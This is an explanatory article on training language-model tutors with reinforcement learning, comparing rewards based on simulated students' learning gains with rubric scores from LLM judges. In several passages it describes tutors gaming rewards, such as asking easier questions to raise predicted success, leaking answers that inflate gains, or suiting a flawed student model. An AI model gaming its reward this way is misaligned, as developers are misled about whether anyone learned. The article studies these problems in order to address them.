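# Rewarding tutoring models for simulated students' learning gains or for rubric scores

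## Tutoring models, rewards and simulated students

A tutoring model is a language model trained or prompted to help a student learn instead of answering for them. Developers can partly achieve this with written instructions, but a growing body of work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. Real students are too slow and expensive for this, so a second language model, called the simulated student, usually plays the learner. The developer can base the reward on what the simulated student can do after the lesson or on how well the lesson meets a written list of criteria for good teaching.

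In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of conversational tutoring, most published between 2022 and August 2026. Only 15 trained a model specifically to tutor, and 14 used simulated students.

### Why models trained to answer questions tutor badly

A chatbot that isn't told to tutor tends to do the student's work. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to 203 students working on programming assignments for a university AI course. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. It gave a complete solution in 55.2% of replies and explained an approach that the student still had to apply in another 40.3%. It asked the student to reason or try in 2.0% of replies and gave a hint in 0.3%. The true share of complete solutions is probably higher,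 because the automatic classifier mistook solutions for explanations far more often than the reverse (57 times against 9 in 300 hand-checked replies). However, the study covers only one course and one small, now old, model, and some of the students presumably wanted working code rather than a lesson. In the experiments that *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reviews, general-purpose chatbots tend to reduce learning, and a main reason is that students ask them for answers.

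In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue that two stages of training lead models to give answers rather than withhold them. The text a model first trains on leans heavily towards questions followed by answers. Developers then tune the model on ratings of single replies, where a reply that withholds something looks unhelpful. A good tutor's question may help the student only several turns later, which a rating of one reply cannot capture.

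In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) at Google tried the obvious remedy of prompting the model to tutor, but it behaved inconsistently. They saw a deeper problem in that a prompt has to spell out what good teaching is, when to do it and when to make an exception, and educational research is far from a full account of that.

Prompted models also kept giving away answers. Researchers call this answer leakage, or telling, and it includes leaving the student only a trivial step such as a final "2+3=?". *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) found leakage in 35.2% of dialogues with GPT-4o prompted to act as a tutor, and in 61.0% with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. The best models of 2026 do much better. Macina and colleagues measured 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7% for Gemini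 3.6 Flash.

Leakage rates are not comparable across studies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked in 29.3% of dialogues in the 2025 tests and in 93% in the 2026 tests, which used a different model to judge leaks and allowed longer dialogues. Comparisons within each study are more informative and suggest that strong models can now hold back an answer without tutoring-specific training, so the case for training rests more on small, cheap models and on other parts of teaching.

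Developers can also train a model to imitate transcripts of good tutoring, but such transcripts are scarce, and imitation can make the model worse at mathematics. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated dialogues of acceptable quality, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.8% to 79.5%. A version they trained by reinforcement learning scored 86.1%.

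### The assistance dilemma

A tutor that withholds answers does not necessarily teach, and it can withhold too much. In 2007 the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven reviewed experiments with Cognitive Tutors, an older family of tutoring programs that gave feedback on each step and hints on request. Students get stuck when a program gives too little help, and they learn little when it gives so much that they don't have to think for themselves. Koedinger and Aleven named this trade-off the assistance dilemma and considered it a fundamental open problem in the science of instruction.

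The assistance dilemma underlies the long debate between advocates of direct instruction and discovery learning. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a reference entry that draws on Koedinger and Aleven's paper, resolving it requires finding the best amount of help for a particular goal and state of the student's knowledge, not deciding which side is right.

Language models can give away answers when tutoring, or help students too little. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests, a simulated student's success rate on a problem rose by 39.3 percentage points after a dialogue with DeepSeek V3, which leaked the solution in 46.6% of dialogues. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model specialized for teaching, leaked it in only 0.9%, but the student improved by just 4.3 points. DeepSeek's gain is inflated because the student retook the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so a leaked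 answer counted as improvement. Even so, several tutors that leaked far less than DeepSeek produced larger gains than LearnLM, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM's training penalized leakage too heavily.

Any reward for a tutor therefore influences how the tutor resolves the assistance dilemma, even if its designer didn't intend this. A tutor rewarded only for correct answers will tend to give students the answers, while one rewarded only for withholding help may leave a struggling student without the help they need.

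### Reinforcement learning on whole dialogues

In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training procedure, each episode starts from a mathematics problem that the simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, solves in 1% to 60% of attempts, so that there is something to teach and some chance of success. Either the student opens with an attempted solution or the tutor opens by asking for one. The two models then alternate until the tutor ends the conversation or it reaches 16 turns. The tutor can plan its replies in hidden text that the student never sees.

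The training program computes a reward only at this point, as one number for the whole dialogue. It then adjusts the tutor's parameters so that the words the tutor used in better dialogues become more likely and those from worse dialogues less likely. The adjustment leaves out the student's words because the aim is to change how the tutor talks. The student is "frozen", meaning that training never alters it. The adjusted tutor then holds new dialogues, and the cycle repeats.

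Scoring the whole dialogue lets a question get credit for an insight that comes five turns later. But a single score doesn't show which turn deserved the credit, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues treat all the tutor's turns alike. A developer could score every turn instead. According to Adak and colleagues, frequent scores are easier for a model to learn from but also easier to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to student learning but are noisy and depend on the simulator.

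"Better" and "worse" need a point of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training models in mathematics, takes it from other attempts at the same problem. The tutor holds a group of dialogues, eight in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' case, and each dialogue receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

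Suppose two of the eight dialogues earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two good dialogues get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. An older method, PPO, needs a second large network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO does not. With GRPO, though, if all eight dialogues earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the tutor learns nothing from that problem. So when telling and teaching earn the same reward, the reward does not train the tutor to stop telling.

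*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, DPO, that instead trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler and takes less compute because it needs no separate reward model and no new dialogues during training. The drawback for tutoring is that the dialogues come from an earlier version of the tutor, so the model isn't trained on the situations that its own new behaviour creates. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor with a multi-turn form of DPO, and its leakage was 35.6%, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model and 10.6% for one of their reinforcement-learning runs.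 They tested only one recipe on one small model, so this is weak evidence about DPO in general.

The choice of algorithm does not determine the reward. GRPO can use any numerical reward, and the preferences for DPO can come from a student's results or from a judgment of the teaching.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends on what the simulated student can do after, or because of, the tutoring. The usual measure is learning gain, which is the student's success rate on a test after the dialogue minus its rate before, sometimes divided by the largest gain possible. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so measuring each rate requires repeated attempts. Macina and colleagues use 16 per rate.

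Here, "learning" means only that the text of a lesson helps the simulated student solve a problem, because a frozen model retains nothing from a conversation once the text is gone. After the lesson, the program tests the student by giving it a problem along with some or all of the dialogue. The designer chooses the problem and which parts of the dialogue the student sees, and different choices can reward quite different tutors.

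A process reward depends on how the tutor taught. It usually requires a rubric (a written list of criteria such as "does not reveal the answer" or "responds to the student's error") and an LLM judge (a language model that scores the dialogue against the rubric). In *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores each finished dialogue on eight dimensions, including accuracy, leakage, Socratic guidance and emotional support. The reward includes no test of what the student learned. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a similar approach in clinical education, with a reward based on a three-axis rubric and a veto for critical failures.

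These terms have a different meaning in research on mathematical reasoning, such as Shao and colleagues' work, where "outcome supervision" scores a finished solution and "process supervision" scores each step towards it. A process reward for a tutor grades the teaching, and it can be one number at the end of the dialogue, as it is for Chang and colleagues. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "alignment-based" and "student-based" work on tutors.

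### The two jobs of a simulated student

Both kinds of training use simulated students, but not always for the same purpose. A simulated student can converse with the tutor, giving it mistakes, questions and half-understood replies to respond to. It can also take the test that determines the tutor's reward.

Many tutors trained on rubric scores use the simulated student only as a conversation partner. Chang and colleagues built an elaborate student that tracks which pieces of knowledge it has mastered, has a profile of five traits such as perseverance and attention, and plans what it will do before writing each reply. A judge then scores the finished dialogue. Macina and colleagues' student both talks with the tutor and takes tests before and after the dialogue. It is an ordinary Llama model with no instructions to act like a learner, so its mistakes are genuine.

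Simulated students have to meet stricter requirements when they are used for measurement. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who used simulated chess players to reward a chess tutor in *StudentSim*, set out two. The simulator should respond as the particular student would, including that student's typical mistakes; otherwise, the tutor learns to help a student unlike the real one. It should also change its response in line with the tutor's guidance, or the reward won't show whether the help worked.

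An unrealistic simulated student gives the tutor unrepresentative practice. If the student's measured learning gains also determine the reward, the harm is more direct, because training rewards the wrong dialogues and pushes the tutor towards them. How closely simulated students resemble real ones therefore matters more for outcome rewards, but it can affect process rewards too. Chang and colleagues' judge, for example, takes the simulated student's state of knowledge into account, so errors in the simulation can affect the score. Adak and colleagues treat judges, reward models and simulated students as parts of the training method, not as neutral instruments.

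Some researchers would reward outcomes, arguing that the purpose of tutoring is learning, so training should reward the tutor for what the student can do afterwards and leave it to find the methods that work. Others would reward process, because they think criteria from teachers and learning science are a better guide to good tutoring than a simulated student's test scores. A third group, including Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Macina and colleagues, would reward the tutor for the student's success but penalize it when a judge finds the teaching unacceptable.

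## The case for rewarding what the simulated student learns

Supporters of outcome rewards argue that a rubric fixes in advance which moves count as good teaching, so a tutor that finds a better one gets no credit for it. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) question whether following established tutoring strategies produces the most learning, and propose using students' results as a reward signal. Macina and colleagues call a learning-gain reward the right objective for a tutoring model, but find it insufficient by itself.

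This argument is strongest where research on teaching gives no firm rule. For example, a tutor often has to choose between showing a worked example and asking the student to solve a problem. *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Shen, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2018) describes one experiment in which worked examples suited inexperienced students and problem solving suited experienced ones. Another experiment, which controlled for time, found the opposite. A rubric writer would have to choose between these findings or leave the question out of the rubric. A tutor rewarded for learning gains could try both methods and keep whichever works for a given kind of student, if the simulated students differ in the ways real ones do.

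Macina and colleagues' results give the argument some support. Their reward penalizes factual errors and handing over the solution, but it doesn't specify any teaching technique. After training, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of their 27-billion-parameter tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. The tutor could have avoided the penalty with hints, analogies or smaller steps, so Macina and colleagues consider the shift towards justification a discovery. I would make a weaker claim, because in their test the student sees only what it wrote during the lesson, which gives an advantage to a tutor that gets the student to write out its reasoning.

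The trained tutor's mix of teaching moves was also closer than any unprompted model's to the mix that frontier models used when given a benchmark's rubric. Supporters of outcome rewards can take this as a sign that the tutor found good teaching on its own, while supporters of rubrics can take it as a sign that the rubric was right.

A tutoring model trained on students' results can also surpass the human tutors it might otherwise imitate. In the transcripts behind TutorMoments, the benchmark Macina and colleagues used for this comparison, human tutors spent roughly 29% of their moves giving answers or solving the problem with the student. When a problem has a definite answer, a program can also check the student's work against it, so no judge has to rate the teaching.

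### Measuring the gain

Macina and colleagues measure the student's starting success rate before the dialogue begins and never show it to the tutor, so the tutor can't inflate the gain by making the student look weak at the start. Even with 16 attempts per rate, the measurement is rough. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

They combine the rates before and after the dialogue into the normalized learning gain:

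normalized gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

Here 1 − pre is the room for improvement. If a student solves a hard problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 10 of 16 after it, the plain gain is 0.375 and the normalized gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. If the same student goes from 12 correct attempts to 14 on an easier problem, the plain gain is 0.125, but the normalized gain is still 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5, because the lesson halved the student's failures in both cases.

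The normalized gain comes from physics education. In *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, Hake (1998) compared 62 introductory mechanics courses, which had 6,542 students in total and started from very different levels. Classes with higher pre-test scores tended to have higher post-test scores (a correlation of +0.55) and smaller plain gains (−0.49), so neither post-test scores nor plain gains allowed a fair comparison. The normalized gain was almost uncorrelated with pre-test scores (+0.02). It averaged 0.48 in courses that made substantial use of interactive methods and 0.23 in traditional ones, though Hake warned that instructors with good results were more likely to send them in.

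Hake applied the formula to class averages, and it is less stable for one simulated student on one problem. In the examples above, one extra correct answer raises the normalized gain by 0.08 on the hard problem and by 0.25 on the easy one. No gain can exceed 1, but a fall from 14 correct attempts to 10 would give −0.25 / 0.125 = −2. Macina and colleagues therefore use the plain difference when the student doesn't improve, and they exclude problems with extreme starting rates.

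Normalization matters little for training with GRPO, which compares dialogues about the same problem. These dialogues share a pre-test rate, so subtracting that rate and dividing by the room for improvement leaves every advantage unchanged. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues leave the pre-test out of their reward and use only the success rate after the dialogue. The pre-test starts to matter when the reward also includes a term on a fixed scale, such as a penalty for leaking the answer, or when researchers compare tutors across problems.

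### What counts as an outcome

The student's next answer is the quickest outcome to obtain. Scarlatos and colleagues use a knowledge-tracing model, which estimates what a student knows from the conversation so far, to predict whether the student's next reply will be correct. This lets them score each tutor turn immediately, without a finished dialogue or a test. The predictions are moderately accurate. Given one correct and one incorrect reply, the model assigns the correct one a higher probability about 76% of the time. However, GPT-3.5 simulated the students in that test data. A tutor can also raise the predicted success rate by asking an easier question, and Scarlatos and colleagues add a rubric partly to discourage this.

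Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measure the student's success rate on the tutored problem. This rate covers the whole solution, not just one reply, but a leaked answer can raise it.

A new problem is a better test of whether the student understood the method. Macina and colleagues built 8,671 pairs of problems in which the second is a variant with different numbers or a different story but the same solution structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each variant with an answer, then solved it without seeing that answer, and the researchers kept only the variants where the two answers matched. Solving the variant shows that something carried over from the lesson, but only to a very similar problem straight afterwards.

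All of these measures count answers as right or wrong, but Yang and colleagues could use a finer measure in chess. Their simulated student sees the tutor's advice about a bad move and chooses again, and the chess engine Stockfish rates how much better the new move is. A decent move gets some reward even if it isn't the best one, and the simulator doesn't rate its own improvement. Few subjects have an equivalent of Stockfish, though, and Yang and colleagues note that other domains would need their own reward functions for free-form answers. Their measure also covers only one revision after one piece of advice, so it can't show whether a player would avoid the same mistake later.

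The last problem affects all of these rewards, because none includes a test days or weeks later. For example, the share of moves in which Macina and colleagues' tutor assigned independent work fell to 0.0% after training. Teachers gradually withdraw support so that students can manage later problems alone, but each training episode ended after one problem, so the tutor was never rewarded for doing so.

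### Delayed rewards and credit for single turns

Extending the episode would make the reward a closer measure of lasting learning, but it would also make it harder to tell which of the tutor's decisions helped. Shen and colleagues tested this trade-off with real students, using a logic tutor that decided whether to present each problem as a worked example or an exercise. A policy trained on immediate rewards worked better than one trained on delayed rewards, but only among students whose learning depended on the policy, so the evidence is limited. They also caution that a short-term boost in performance may not lead to long-term learning.

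*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes a tutoring platform that compromises by rewarding a weighted sum of the student's success when reattempting a question and their performance over the whole practice session. Success on the reattempt is easy to attribute to the help just given, while performance over the session reflects more of what the designers wanted.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training gives every turn in a dialogue equal credit, so even a useless remark earns a reward if the dialogue succeeds. This should partly average out over many dialogues, since useful questions will appear more often in the successful ones, but the model learns inefficiently.

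A more selective approach is to estimate how promising each point in the conversation is. Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, give a reward of +1 when the student solves the problem, −1 if the student hasn't solved it by the end of the dialogue, and 0 for all other turns. They then learn a value, Q, for each action in each state:

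Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × highest Q in the next state

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9 and a hint leads straight to the solution, the hint has a value of 1. A question that reliably brings the student to the point where that hint works has a value of 0.9, and the turn before it has a value of 0.81. Earlier turns therefore get credit even though the reward comes only at the end. As a side effect, the discount makes quick solutions worth more than slow ones, and a tutor can often get a quick solution by helping too much.

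### Planning over a compressed student state

These values are hard to estimate for whole conversations because almost no two conversations are the same. Nam and colleagues therefore reduce each conversation to 25 numbers. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, answers a list of questions about it, such as whether the student is asking for something or sounds positive, and other models estimate how much mathematics the student has contributed. A small planner uses these numbers to pick one of four actions: instruct, encourage, refocus a distracted student or ask a question. The language model then writes a reply that carries out the action. The planner takes little enough computation to train without specialized chips, and a developer can see which action it chose at each turn.

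They trained it on 3,000 simulated dialogues about one problem on average speed. They then looked for points where the action with the highest Q-value differed from the usual one, had the language model continue the conversation with the higher-valued action, and added 2,500 dialogues produced this way. The share of successful dialogues in the data rose from 74.6% to 82.8%. The best planner used an algorithm that deliberately gives low value estimates to actions the data don't cover. In 300 test conversations with a simulated student, it succeeded substantially more often than a prompted tutor.

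On seven new problems from GSM8K, however, its advantage over prompting was too small to be significant. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, a paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions, tests what appears to be a later version of the method. It reports 50% better long-term student outcomes than prompting on GSM8K, again with simulated students.

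Compressing a conversation into 25 numbers loses information, and the planner has to treat two conversations alike if their numbers match. Nam and colleagues suspect that this is why a planner trained to imitate the prompted tutor did worse than that tutor. Their outcome measure is also weaker than a test after the lesson. A language model looks for the correct answer in the student's messages during the conversation, so an answer copied from the tutor would count.

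*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) uses a similar division of labour to decide what to teach next. The planner is trained only on a simple statistical model of a student, which produces only right or wrong responses. After training, a language model conducts the conversation and judges the student's replies, and the planner uses those judgments to choose the next topic.

### Tutors trained on learning gains before language models

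Researchers were training tutoring programs by reinforcement learning long before chatbots, and some early programs were rewarded for speed. Shen and colleagues describe RLATES, a system for teaching database design that Iglesias and colleagues trained on simulated students with time as the reward. Real students who used it spent significantly less time than those who used a version without reinforcement learning, but they didn't show significantly more knowledge in the exam. The result supports the basic case for outcome rewards, which is that a developer who wants learning should reward learning itself, rather than something that tends to accompany it.

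*Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter* (Chi, 2009) used students' learning gains to derive rules for Cordillera, a physics tutor that held conversations with students. At each step, Cordillera could ask the student for the next part of the solution or state it, and could ask for a justification or skip it. Chi first had 64 students work with a version that made these choices at random. She derived rules for when to make each choice from their records and normalized gains, then tested the rules on 37 new students.

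The new students' average normalized gain was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for the first group, but the difference wasn't significant. Chi hadn't assigned students to the groups at random, which also weakened the comparison. The trained tutor told students more and asked them less than the random one did, so rewarding real learning gains didn't automatically make the tutor more Socratic.

For a second attempt, Chi used the data from both groups and tried more ways of describing the student's state. She derived one set of rules to increase learning and another to minimize it, and students taught with the first set learned more. In *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system*, Chi, VanLehn and colleagues (2011) stress that students in both conditions were taught the same content, so the difference came from the tutor's decisions. This is good evidence that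 such decisions matter and that learning gains can distinguish better ones from worse ones. It is weaker evidence that the training produced a good tutor, because the comparison tutor was designed to teach badly. Shen and colleagues' 2018 review reported that most earlier work of this kind found no significant difference in learning between trained and random policies.

Part of the difficulty was getting enough data. Chi needed three months to collect results from the second group, whose members each spent about five hours with the tutor, while Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues could simulate dialogues from a set of 10,000 training problems. *Reinforcement Learning of Pedagogical Policies in Adaptive and Intelligent Educational Systems* (2009) considered it infeasible to train a tutor from scratch on real students. *RLTutor* (2021) instead fitted a knowledge-tracing model to students' study histories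 and trained the teaching policy on that model. This solves the shortage of students. But as *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, no student model is completely accurate, and a policy may learn to suit the model instead of the student.

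## The case for rewarding how the tutor teaches

If a tutor can learn to suit a simulated student instead of a real one, the simulated student's test results are a doubtful basis for judging teaching. Supporters of process rewards would rather use a rubric, which can draw on research about human learners. Macina and colleagues, who reward learning gains, concede that their simulated student lacks the working memory, emotions and developmental misconceptions of a human learner. A twelve-year-old may lose track of a long explanation or give up after a third correction. A Llama model doesn't get discouraged, so rewarding its test results does little to train the tutor to be patient, whereas a rubric can require patience.

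Research on human learners also supports particular teaching moves. Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie's ICAP framework, for example, holds that students learn more as they move from passively receiving material to working with it actively, constructing something of their own and discussing it. A rubric writer can turn this into a criterion such as "asks the student to explain the step". Macina and colleagues draw on the same research for a central idea in their outcome reward, hiding the tutor's words during the test.

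Rubrics can also cover things that a test score doesn't measure. Macina and colleagues found that affirmations made up 1.7% of their tutor's moves before training and 2.0% after. They call this an "affect gap" and attribute it to a reward that gives no credit for encouragement. When they trained a small tutor without their checks for factual errors and leaked solutions, its rating for factual correctness fell from 4.19 to 3.43 out of 5, but the simulated student's learning gain fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They trained each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. For safety, a rubric can include a veto, as ClinTutor-R1 does for critical failures in clinical teaching.

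A rubric can score each turn as soon as the tutor has written it, so a good question earns credit even if the rest of the dialogue goes badly. Teachers can also read a rubric and object to it, which is much easier than working out why a particular lesson raised a Llama model's test score. For *MMTutorBench*, a benchmark of mathematics tutoring, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had experts check every rubric, and the experts corrected about 13%.

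However, research on teaching is a less solid foundation than this argument suggests. Jurenka and colleagues, in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, cite a review that drew thirty instructional principles from only nine sources, and they note that most of the underlying studies used small, homogeneous groups. The findings also may not transfer to AI tutors. Google's LearnLM Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, suggests that Socratic questioning works partly because students trust and respect their teacher, whereas they see an AI system more as a service and may just want the answer. The team offers this as a conjecture, without an experiment. If it is right, a rubric based on human teaching could reward techniques that work less well for an AI tutor.

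### How a rubric becomes a number

The developer first writes criteria that a judge can apply. Some are general, such as "is factually correct", and others are specific to a problem. MMTutorBench has 770 problems, each about a difficult step in handwritten mathematics. Each problem has its own rubric, based on a teacher's video explanation. A judge scores the response 0 or 1 on each of six criteria: whether it identifies the key idea, names the right operation, carries it out correctly, stops before the rest of the solution, is brief, and is coherent.

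The judge can be a general-purpose model with the rubric in its prompt, or a reward model trained on earlier ratings. A prompt is easier to change, but a reward model can learn distinctions that raters made but nobody wrote down.

The developer then has to combine the scores. Suppose a student expands 3(x + 4) = 27 as 3x + 4 = 27. One tutor replies, "What does the 3 in front of the bracket multiply?" Another replies, "Good try! You forgot to multiply the 4, so it's 3x + 12 = 27 and x = 5." A judge might score them like this:

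| Criterion | Guiding question | Worked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no factual errors | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the solution to the student | 1 | 0 |
| Responds to the student's error | 1 | 1 |
| Encourages the student | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With a plain average, the two replies earn the same reward, and training would not favour either. If leaving the solution to the student counts double, the question earns 0.8 and the worked answer 0.6. If giving away the solution is a veto, the worked answer earns 0. Choosing the weights therefore involves a judgement about teaching, just as choosing the criteria does.

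A total score can also hide a trade-off. On 66 of the MMTutorBench problems, GPT-4o's study mode scored 3.15 out of 6 and ordinary GPT-4o scored 3.21. Study mode identified the key idea more often (62% versus 53%), but it kept to the current step in only 11% of responses, versus 29% for the ordinary version.

### PEARL

Chang and colleagues' system, PEARL, applies this approach to whole dialogues, with a simulated student that converses but takes no test.

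The simulator lets the developers set which units of knowledge a student has mastered and how active, persevering, quick to understand, articulate and attentive the student is. A language model breaks each problem's solution into these units, and fixed rules link each unit to its prerequisites. Students with higher ability settings answered correctly more often, so the controls have at least some of the intended effect. All eight dialogues in a training group start with the same problem and the same student, which makes it fairer to compare them.

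The judge has the reference solution to compare with the dialogue, and most of its eight dimensions contain several criteria:

| Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct explanations, calculations and feedback |
| Leakage control | No premature answers or key steps |
| Completeness | Necessary steps covered, mistakes addressed, correct answer reached |
| Cognitive load | Clear, concise and relevant messages of a suitable length |
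| Socratic guidance | Questions that keep the student doing most of the work |
| Metacognition | Prompts to find mistakes and check reasoning, with a summary of the method |
| Adaptivity | A change of strategy or difficulty when the student needs it |
| Emotional support | An encouraging tone that treats mistakes as chances to learn |

The first three dimensions cover correctness and the task, the next four cover the teaching process, and the last covers the student's feelings. The leakage criterion allows a tutor to explain directly once the student has made enough attempts, stays stuck or asks for an explanation. This gives the judge a way to handle the assistance dilemma. But the exception for students who ask is generous, since Asher and colleagues identified requests for answers as a main reason general-purpose chatbots reduce learning.

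To turn the scores into a reward, the program first sets all of a dialogue's scores to zero if the dialogue is incomplete. It then averages the criteria within each dimension and rounds the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that the tutor isn't trained on tiny fluctuations in the judge's scores. A small penalty discourages long dialogues. For example, a dialogue that scores 0.9 but runs five turns longer than the shortest completed one in its group drops to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98⁵, or about 0.89. The penalty can't lower its score below 0.8, the bottom of its band, so a dialogue can't outscore one in a higher band just by being shorter.

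Finally, the program calculates a separate advantage for each dimension and averages the eight:

advantage = average over the eight dimensions of (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the program averaged the raw scores before calculating advantages, dimensions with widely varying scores would dominate the training. In Chang and colleagues' tests, calculating each dimension's advantage separately raised the leakage-control score from 74.1 to 84.7 out of 100. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If eight dialogues are almost equally encouraging, a slightly warmer tone in one of them can count as much as a large difference in leakage. Rounding removes some of these cases. Accuracy has only one eighth of the weight, and a low accuracy score doesn't override the others, so a tutor can make up for a factual error by doing well on other dimensions.

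The tutor, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, first learned to imitate dialogues in which DeepSeek-V3.2 taught the simulated student, and was then trained by reinforcement learning. Without the length penalty, reinforcement learning raised the tutor's average score from 81.5 to 88.6 but lengthened dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. The final version, which added separate advantages, rounding and the penalty, averaged 92.9, with dialogues of 6.9 rounds.

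Those scores come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so Chang and colleagues also had Gemini-3.1-Pro evaluate the tutor. It gave the trained tutor 84.2, compared with 69.1 for the original model, 85.7 for GPT-5.1 and 90.4 for Gemini-3-Flash. The trained tutor improved most in metacognition (37.0 to 82.6) and leakage control (41.1 to 76.5), while accuracy rose only from 85.7 to 88.6. This check is not fully independent, because PEARL's judge was trained on ratings by Gemini-3-Pro, a closely related model.

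The blind comparisons by experienced teachers are better evidence. Counting ties as half, the teachers preferred PEARL to the original model in 66% of comparisons, and to two other open tutoring models in 80% and 83%. They preferred it to GPT-5.1 in only 43% and to Gemini-3-Flash in 41%. The judges' scores also improved when PEARL taught two other kinds of simulated student. Training on a rubric can therefore produce dialogues that teachers like better, not just ones that a language model scores higher. But Chang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone learned more from these dialogues, and they leave long-term learning by real students to future work.

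### Scoring single turns in a science tutor

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, use a simpler reward that scores each tutor turn. They wanted a tutor that would lead primary-school children to a scientific idea by asking questions. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate 797 dialogues in Chinese, about half of them reconstructed from the logs of a science platform and the rest synthetic. They then applied GRPO with this reward:

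R = α × cognitive depth + β × engagement − γ × directness

Cognitive depth uses Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from 1 (remembering) to 6 (creating). An LLM judge assigns a level to the child's message and to the tutor's reply, and the score is the difference divided by 5. Engagement is a score from 0 to 1 for surface features that tended to go with follow-up questions in the platform's logs, such as rhetorical questions, analogies, superlatives and invitations to guess. Directness is the share of the problem's key terms that the tutor uses before the child does. If the topic is photosynthesis, the tutor loses points for saying "photosynthesis" unless the child's last message contained the word.

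In the full version, α and β are both 0.4 and γ is 0.2. If a child's question is at level 1 and the tutor's reply is at level 4, cognitive depth is 0.6. With an engagement score of 0.5 and one of four key terms revealed, the reward is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.39.

None of these components measures whether the child understood the reply. The cognitive depth score even rises when the tutor asks a question that is far too hard, and the directness score can miss a tutor that explains the whole idea in everyday words. These weaknesses are specific to this rubric, and PEARL's criteria for adaptivity and leakage are meant to catch both. But the weaknesses show how much a developer can lose by turning a principle of good teaching into something easy to count.

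Wang and colleagues tested the tutors on 30 new questions with a simulated child. A tutor succeeded if the child expressed the target idea within four rounds and the tutor never used a key term:

| Tutor | Success | Used a key term |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with a Socratic prompt | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After imitation | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After GRPO with the full reward | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| After GRPO without the directness penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |

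Surprisingly, the tutor used fewer key terms when the reward did not penalize them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for useful hints, and so worked against the engagement score. This is plausible, but the two GRPO versions differ by only six successes and three cases of leakage. Wang and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points in each success rate and treat smaller gaps as only indicative. The improvement over the original model is easier to trust than the ranking of the two rewards.

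### LearnLM

Google's work on LearnLM takes a different approach to what the rubric should contain. For the first version, Jurenka and colleagues collected principles from educators, such as not giving away solutions too early and noticing when a learner is struggling. Teachers then wrote a small set of "golden conversations" to demonstrate the desired behaviour. They followed a rubric that specified a lesson, a type of learner and the teaching moves to include. The model learned to imitate these conversations and synthetic ones. Jurenka and colleagues considered reinforcement learning the most promising next step but had not yet used it.

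In *LearnLM*, Google's LearnLM Team (2024) concluded from feedback from schools, companies and government agencies that no single definition of good teaching would suit every age, subject and culture. The team therefore trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer gives it. Each training conversation starts with a different set of instructions, such as "do not reveal the answer" or "use a motivating tone". Human raters judge how well individual replies follow the instructions, and a reward model trained on these ratings scores new replies during reinforcement learning. The team found this significantly more effective than imitation alone, because the ratings captured subtle differences in how to apply an instruction during a long conversation.

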